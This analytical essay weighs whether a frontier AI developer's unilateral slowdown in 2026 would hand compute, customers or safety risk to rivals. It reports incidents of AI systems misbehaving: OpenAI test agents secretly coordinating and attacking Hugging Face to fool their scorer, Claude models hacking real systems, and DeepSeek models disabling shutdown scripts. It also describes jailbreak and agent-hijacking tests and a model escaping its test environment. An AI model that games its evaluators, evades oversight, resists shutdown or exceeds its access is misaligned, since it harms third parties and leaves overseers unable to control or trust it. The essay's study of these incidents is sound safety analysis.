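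OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 shows how quickly other work can absorb the freed capacity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it carried out smaller runs and tests. Much other research also had to wait until OpenAI had moved it into more secure computing environments, starting with safety and alignment work. A new monitoring system, which looks for signs that a model is stealing data or trying to defeat its safeguards, used about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitored.

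*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, demand for the new Astra model had strained OpenAI's capacity so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company turning away paying customers has few idle chips to rent to a competitor.

A company can also undo part of its own slowdown by moving compute to other work. Rojas quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the time lost to the pretraining delay. If the waiting chips went to the later stages of training instead, as one sceptic suggested, Anthropic would give up still less progress. Either change would make the slowdown smaller than it looked, but rivals would gain nothing from it.

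In a long halt, by contrast, the developer would stop ordering new chips and renewing contracts, and the sellers would offer that capacity to other buyers. As long as chips are scarce, rivals would probably take nearly all of it, perhaps at a lower price than before. American electricity is a cautionary example. One study cited by Chen and colleagues put leakage there at 42 per cent, but the total could have exceeded 100 per cent, because as power stations switched from coal to gas, the United States exported more coal and the world produced more gas.

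Even if a rival got every chip, leakage would not necessarily be 100 per cent. The rival might use the chips to serve its own customers rather than for research, or get less research out of them because it was already short of engineers. American export restrictions would prevent Chinese laboratories from legally buying many of the best chips. Leakage could exceed 100 per cent only if the rival used the chips better than the developer that gave them up, or if the pause also brought the rival extra money or staff.

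A developer that slows down can most reliably keep chips from rivals by continuing to pay for them. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies would keep their compute but move it from capability research to serving customers and safety work. They could do this for as long as customers or investors were willing to pay.

### Customers and investors

Stopping a training run leaves a developer's existing products on the market. Rojas reports that Anthropic's whole range stayed on sale during the delay, including two models it had released only three weeks earlier. Customers have little reason to leave until a competitor sells something clearly better, so this form of leakage should begin months after the slowdown does.

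How fast customers leave depends on how hard it is to switch. Rojas notes that businesses plan around predictable release dates and have built Anthropic's coding and agent tools deep into their software. That makes leaving expensive. But some customers use routing services, which can send each request to any of several developers' models. These customers may only need to change their settings to switch.

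Chinese developers are already winning American customers. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report cites Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. It found that companies liked Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work, and it warned that removing them later would take years. If so, customers who left during an American slowdown might not come back when it ended.

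But these companies adopted Chinese models for their price and flexibility, while American developers were rapidly releasing new models, so their choice is poor evidence of what a slowdown would do. Lost customers also differ in how much they help rivals. A business that downloads a Chinese model's weights and runs them on its own machines may pay the developer nothing. In that case, an American developer loses revenue that could have paid for research, but no competitor gains it. A customer who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI does far more to finance a rival's next model.

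Investors matter at least as much, since they pay for chips years before customers do. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on the day it announced its delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A single day's price proves little, especially since the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks and the essay announcing the delay also proposed a law that would slow its competitors. Still, a rise that large suggests investors did not expect a short pause to ruin Anthropic.

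OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that shifting the company's focus towards safety would involve some loss, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He thought the loss was worth accepting to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

### The delays and withdrawals of 2026

Anthropic's training delay is too small and too recent to show much about leakage. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks, though they thought their model slightly underestimated the effect. Even if leakage were 100 per cent, Anthropic's rivals would together gain only what Anthropic normally achieves in two or three days, which would be impossible to distinguish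 from the ordinary variation in when companies release models.

Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial". The two descriptions are compatible because Amodei is comparing six weeks on one model's schedule with the gap of a few months between American companies, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive. The effect of a delay also depends on how fast models are improving. ABC News reports that METR, a non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a full six-week stop would lose as much progress as a 12-week stop would have in 2025, though Anthropic's delay is not a full stop.

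Rojas reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse had improved. Researchers may learn more about customers from this kind of pause, because a competitor can release a better model than those the company is selling while the company has a stronger one finished but cannot sell it. Sales figures for the period would show how many customers waited.

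OpenAI's August pause may have been the first time that a frontier laboratory committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic did not follow. It released new models in September, October and November, though it had probably begun training the earliest of them before OpenAI paused. The releases are good evidence that a rival will continue when a competitor slows down, but not that it will speed up, as leakage requires.

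OpenAI did not obviously lose customers either. It launched Astra within about five weeks of announcing the slowdown, and then had more demand than it could serve. It might have had more customers, or the same number sooner, without the pause, so there may have been some leakage. But the demand is evidence against the idea that a few weeks' restraint drives customers away for good.

In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers still had GPT-6 Astra until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and OpenAI could apply what it had learned from the failed model to the next one, so it gave up some revenue but perhaps little progress. The case shows that a company can skip a release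 and return with a new model soon afterwards, but it is almost no evidence of where researchers or chips would go in a real halt.

The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July is the closest thing to an experiment on where customers go. The US government chose the dates, so the interruption did not depend on how far along Anthropic's next model was or how confident the company felt. Customers who relied on the withdrawn models had to switch at once to an older Claude model or a competitor's. Anthropic could keep training throughout, so the episode is not evidence about where talent or compute would go.

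To measure leakage, a researcher would need to know how much each affected customer used rival models before, during and after those weeks. An increase that lasted, rather than disappearing in July, would mean that rivals had kept customers instead of serving them temporarily. Anthropic, its competitors, the cloud companies that resell their models and the routing services all hold parts of this record, but none of them seems to have published it for that period. The data would be hard to interpret anyway, because the government also limited the initial release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which may have kept some customers from switching to it. Twenty days is also too short for most businesses to rebuild software designed around one company's model, so the figures would miss customers who decided to leave but took until autumn to do it.

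## Whether rival developers are less careful

A unilateral slowdown backfires only if the rival is dangerous enough. In the main example, the rival had to be more than 2.25 times as dangerous as the careful developer had been. Nobody can measure that ratio. Outsiders can compare developers' published policies, their models' safety test results, how well their safeguards resist attack, and publicly known incidents. They know much less about security, because companies rarely disclose how they protect their model weights. They know least about whether a developer would stop an expensive project when its own staff warned that something was wrong, which matters most for loss of control.

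### American companies compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered public documents and test results up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0. Three of the areas appear below.

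| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D− | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F |

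Anthropic outscores xAI by more than it outscores Z.ai or Alibaba, so a company's nationality is a poor guide to its grade. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a failed test to a decision about release. If Anthropic slowed down, the change in care by this measure would be small if OpenAI took its place and large if xAI did. Anthropic's score is about four times xAI's, but that does not make xAI four times as likely to cause a catastrophe, because the scores are not probabilities.

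The index also rewards disclosure. One of its six areas is information sharing, and the grade for safety frameworks depends on what a company has published. The institute concedes that it struggles to tell a company that does little on safety from one that publishes little about it. It takes official reports as truthful and does not try to grade how well companies protect model weights.

The grades for current harms depend more on how models behave, since they draw on safety benchmarks and documented incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba are only one step behind OpenAI and Google here, and ahead of Meta and xAI. That comparison has its own bias, because the reviewers also counted lawsuits, and a company with hundreds of millions of users in a country with independent courts will face more of them.

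Attacks on the safeguards give more direct evidence. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports how much an attacker would have to spend to make four American models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. Those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, although Google's overall grade is far better than xAI's.

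Newer models still differ in how well they resist misuse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that a single attempt gets past the chemical-weapons safeguards at 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries to have an even chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and about 49 against GPT-6.2 Astra. Such tests measure protection against misuse, so a company could do well in them and still lose control of its own systems.

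### The Hugging Face incident

The index, published in July 2026, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. That same month, OpenAI lost control of one of its own risk assessments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was testing how well several models, with weaker safeguards than its public products, could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work without internet access and, in most cases, without contact with one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up.

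Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their task, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

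OpenAI had received warnings. Agents had been leaving one another messages since 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw the messages and the agents' forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these warnings were. Their team repaired the affected server, which also wiped the agents' message board, and testing resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

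On this account, nobody at OpenAI knowingly took the risk. The tests continued because the people who could have stopped them did not understand what their colleagues had seen. A developer that sincerely intends to stop when warned can still fail to stop for the same reason.

The account of who knew what comes from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, notes in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agreed scope excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the intrusion extended and how good the company's planned fixes were. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their findings are therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of how well OpenAI's managers responded.

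### Anthropic's smaller failures

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations, using mostly basic techniques. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment.

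The three models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and continued. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems. The newest model, an internal research version, stopped once it realised that its target was real. This may be a sign of progress, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

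The first incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Perhaps nobody would have known without the search, so a developer with no reported incidents may not have looked for any. Companies that investigate and publish can therefore appear more dangerous than those that do neither.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. On 30 July the company called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, after the UK AI Security Institute had reported another unauthorised attack by Mythos 5, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

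Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed. A model may learn to cheat if a task rewards cheating or can't be solved honestly. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded its agents for probing forbidden parts of their environment, and that they did so more and more during the run.

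If this explanation is right, any developer that trains agents in the same way runs the same risk, and much of the work of avoiding it is tedious checking. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks. It admits its reviewers wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings. A developer with fewer staff or a tighter schedule might leave more bad tasks in place, but without comparable figures from Anthropic's rivals, nobody can say how much safer this checking makes Anthropic.

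### Who could order a stop

Both companies stopped some work once they understood what had happened. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs. These steps set work back by days or weeks. OpenAI gave up more in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had a successor on sale by November. None of this shows what either company would do if safety required a year's delay.

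Written rules give some indication of who could order a longer stop. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has not defined who decides. The reviewers credited Anthropic with having a designated officer for its scaling policy and outside reviews of its risk reports. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, has weakened earlier promises to pause.

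Outside auditors could reveal more about how companies respond to warnings. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire such auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Chinese rules and commitments

China has had binding national rules on generative AI since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. Companies offering such services to the public in mainland China must use lawfully obtained training data and keep outputs consistent with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm.

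The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. They therefore do not restrict training a frontier model or using it inside a laboratory, and they set no limits on dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. The OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face was for internal use only, so such rules would not have applied to it.

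Chinese guidance on catastrophic risk is mostly voluntary. A national standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, and the 2025 revision discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy, published a more detailed framework for frontier developers, with warning thresholds for several dangerous abilities. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed general safety commitments in December 2024.

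The companies have published little to show how they keep such commitments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 to develop and publish a framework for severe risks. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that none of Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published one. Its reviewers said that relying on government guidance as a strategy for highly advanced AI was "complete passivity".

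In Just Security, a former US official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department goes further, writing that American developers test rigorously and document their work extensively while Chinese developers "do neither". That is too sweeping, because the institute's reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, and Z.ai for its incident response and its precautions when using models internally. The official also blames foreign testers for paying too little attention to Chinese models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment from the UK AI Security Institute, nearly three years after that body began work.

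Chinese companies seem to follow the rules that bind them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. If Beijing made precautions against catastrophic risk compulsory and checked them as seriously as it checks political content, Chinese developers might quickly become more careful.

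### What tests of Chinese models found

In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a safety test of 15 open-weight models. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, Arena selected 735 dangerous requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Each model received every request five times while working as an agent in a closed environment.

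On average, the models complied in about 15 per cent of runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied in 8.4 per cent, the second-lowest rate after the American Inkling 2 Small's 3.6 per cent. M3.1 Flash, from MiniMax, which is also Chinese, complied in 44.2 per cent and carried out 68.3 per cent of the requests at least once in five tries. With a gap that large between two Chinese companies' models, "Chinese developers" is too broad a category for judging care. Arena tested no closed models, so its results don't show how Kimi compares with Claude or GPT.

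Refusals also matter less when anyone can download a model and train them away, because the damage then depends more on what the model can do. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, examined Kimi K3's cyber abilities. TechInformed reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The two agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

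Chinese models can also get out of test environments. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* reports that Frontier Security, an outside research firm, said Kimi K3 had escaped one that the British institute had developed. After similar failures, OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their mistakes. Moonshot's response would be better evidence of its care than the escape, but it is harder to judge from outside whether that response was as thorough.

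On balance, the evidence suggests that Chinese developers publish less about catastrophic risk than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and probably prepare less for it. It does not show that they are more careless than every American company or that they would ignore a clear warning, and it cannot establish that they are 2.25 times as dangerous.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

A developer in a race has more reason to ignore warnings, so China's intentions affect how careful its laboratories are likely to be. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is less evidence of China racing to superintelligence than talk of a race suggests. Abiri cites the paper among works challenging the idea of an AI arms race. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines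 technology companies as power brokers in the contest. Rendall and colleagues cite it in describing how belief in a race took hold in the United States.

Beijing's public policy fits this view fairly well. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 Xi Jinping said AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Such speeches are weak evidence, because a country that is behind has good reason to call for cooperation while it catches up, and many see the new organisation as a rival to American-led efforts.

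The companies' ambitions are stronger evidence on the other side. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. DeepSeek no longer had a top-ten model when the Future of Life Institute selected companies for its index, but the institute kept it because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". CAISI notes that Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and soon announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money. Chinese laboratories now face some of the same commercial pressure as American ones.

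A company can aim for superintelligence without its government organising a national race to get there first. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, which fits poorly with a state plan to gain a decisive advantage because it gives competitors the results. That could change if Chinese models took the lead or Beijing came to see them as military assets. For now, the evidence suggests that China has ambitious companies and a government that wants to lead in AI but doesn't treat being first to superintelligence as its top priority.

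This only partly answers the argument about rivals, because Chinese laboratories would still close the gap if American ones stopped, whatever the Chinese government intended. But a government that is not yet racing is freer to require precautions or join a slowdown.

### A safe model in the wrong hands

Better safety practices in China would not reassure someone who mainly fears domination. The censorship CAISI measured is a small example, since a model that reliably avoids forbidden subjects in Chinese is doing what its developer and the government want.

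Safety scores can blur the difference between whom a developer serves and whether it would lose control of its models. The Future of Life Institute includes military use under current harms, alongside benchmarks of how models respond to dangerous requests. The United States accuses Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek of supporting the Chinese military, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. Even if the accusation is true, it is weak evidence about whether the companies would lose control of their models.

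American companies also work with their own armed forces, and they have limited control over how their models are used. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it feared domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Yet when journalists asked Amodei about the model's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the system had been used, according to the institute. Still, Anthropic could publicly refuse its government and stay in business, which a Chinese laboratory would have much less freedom to do, however carefully it trained its models.

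## What DeepSeek's 2025 releases showed

The best-known follower to nearly catch up with the American frontier is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published the weights of several models close to the best American ones within a year, starting in December 2024. If the argument about less careful rivals is right, such a rival should reach the frontier soon after the leaders and at low cost. Its models should have weaker safeguards than the leaders' models, and its progress should make the leaders hurry.

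### How far behind

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024. It released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. It then released an improved R1, called R1-0528, in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 on 1 December (DeepSeek, 2025).

DeepSeek considered these models close to the American frontier. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rates V3 as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the company compared R1 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek claimed that V3.2 had reached the level of GPT-5, and *Rank4Gen* (2026), a paper about document search, repeats that claim. CAISI (2026), an outside evaluator, also compared V4 Pro, DeepSeek's next large model, with other models.

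| DeepSeek model | Comparable American model | Who compared them | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek | 7 |
| R1 (January 2025) | o1 (preview September 2024, full version December) | DeepSeek | 1.5 to 4 |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | DeepSeek | 4 |
| V4 Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (early 2026) | DeepSeek | 2 |
| V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | CAISI | 8 |

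CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results and included unpublished tasks, so its figure for V4 Pro is more reliable than DeepSeek's. If V4 Pro was only about as good as GPT-5, V3.2 had probably not matched GPT-5 in every area the previous December. It may have matched GPT-5 in mathematics, where a version that used more computing power reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made a similar claim in September 2026, saying that V4.1-Flash beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests.

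The gap also varied by subject. CAISI published these scores, in per cent, for the 2025 models:

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

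DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5 came out in the same month. V3.1 scored less than 8 points below GPT-5 on science questions, but it solved little more than half as many hacking challenges, which matter more for catastrophic misuse.

DeepSeek soon followed the frontier but never took the lead, and it did not remain the top Chinese developer. Its V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had tested by April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June, and by December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead. A leader that slowed down would therefore have several followers to watch, and it could lose its lead even if one of them also slowed down.

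### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final training. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Reuters reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

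The V3 figure is the cost of one successful training run. According to the technical report, it leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. If each chip cost $30,000, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million.

The figure is believable within those limits. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict that a model of V3's size should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. It concludes that V3 followed the known relationship between a model's size and the computing needed to train it.

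V3 looks cheaper against some models than others. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, eleven times as many as V3, and performed no better. But Llama used all its parameters for every word, which made it expensive to train. Amodei argued in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that the cost of reaching a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. If Sonnet cost $30 million, that trend alone would have cut the cost of an equally good model to about $11 million nine months later. DeepSeek's cost was lower than that, but only by a factor of about two. Amodei was a competitor and was arguing for chip controls at the time, though his reasoning doesn't depend on that.

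The low-cost prediction is therefore right about the final training run but misleading about the whole development effort. A follower also saves money because the leader has already found out what works. If the leaders stopped, DeepSeek would have to pay for more failed experiments itself.

DeepSeek's models were not always cheaper to use than American ones. CAISI found in September 2025 that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. But by April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons.

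### How easily the safeguards failed

Within days of R1's release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested how easily a user could trick it into helping with harmful requests. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 that covers cybercrime, misinformation and other harms. A program that searched for ways past the model's refusals succeeded with all 50, and the assessment cost less than $50.

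The same attack worked on OpenAI's o1 26 per cent of the time and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36 per cent of the time, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But other American models did almost as badly as R1. GPT-4o failed 86 per cent of the time, according to Cisco, and Meta's Llama 3.1 failed 96 per cent of the time, according to Futurism. In a sample of 50 requests, R1 and Llama differ by two, which could easily be chance.

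Cisco, which sells a product that tests and protects AI models, advised businesses in its post to use protection from outside suppliers. It also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged R1's safety, but the experiment did not test this. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, offers the simpler explanation that DeepSeek had not given R1 much safety training. The study found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than V3. It also found that R1 could write prompts that defeated its own safeguards and those of small models from Google and Meta.

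CAISI's much broader evaluation that autumn compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, yet it complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole their users' passwords.

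CAISI had a political reason to look for faults. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". The test conditions may also have put DeepSeek at a disadvantage. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran downloaded copies of Chinese models on its own servers and warned that tests through the developers' services might give different results, especially for safeguards. If it tested DeepSeek's models the same way in 2025, they lacked any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. The results would then be a good guide to what a criminal could do with the downloaded model, but not to how safe DeepSeek's app is.

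*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper in Nature, rates the model's built-in safety as "moderate", comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. That comparison fits Cisco's results fairly well. The paper concedes that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that further training could remove its protections. It calls R1's safety "superior" when combined with the company's risk control system, but DeepSeek has an interest in that claim, and the system does not come with the weights.

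Despite their different interests, all three evaluators found R1 easier to misuse than the best-protected American models. Replacing Anthropic's models or OpenAI's o1 with DeepSeek's would therefore have weakened safeguards, as predicted, though replacing Meta's would have made little difference.

### Easy to misuse, hard to control

None of these 2025 tests measured loss of control, because jailbroken models and hijacked agents still do what a person wants, whether that person is the user or an attacker.

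Two Chinese organisations tested DeepSeek's models for loss of control in the autumn of 2026. Fangcun AI, which took no money from DeepSeek, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model, when warned of imminent shutdown, disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the instructions explicitly required it to allow the shutdown. In a separate test, it stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

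DeepSeek paid for the other evaluation, but agreed to the fee in advance and could not change the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of relevant cases without added guardrails and 12 per cent with them. The model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long.

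The drop from 39 to 2 per cent in Fangcun's tests suggests that the model was too persistent in its task, rather than determined to survive. Both organisations warned that the models often seemed to recognise when they were being tested, and so might behave differently in ordinary use. In any case, V4 Pro's limited abilities make it less dangerous in this respect than a stronger model with the same habits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's. R1's poor jailbreak results are therefore no reason to think that DeepSeek would be more likely than OpenAI to lose control of a powerful system.

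### DeepSeek's rule for publishing weights

DeepSeek's safety work improved in 2026. Concordia AI found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version, though determined attackers could still cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle, as Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

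When the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June, DeepSeek had no published framework for severe risks. It published one on 3 December. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish its weights after standard checks.
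- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse the risks further, reduce them and get its ethics committee's approval.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek must also document that the risk is safely below its red lines.

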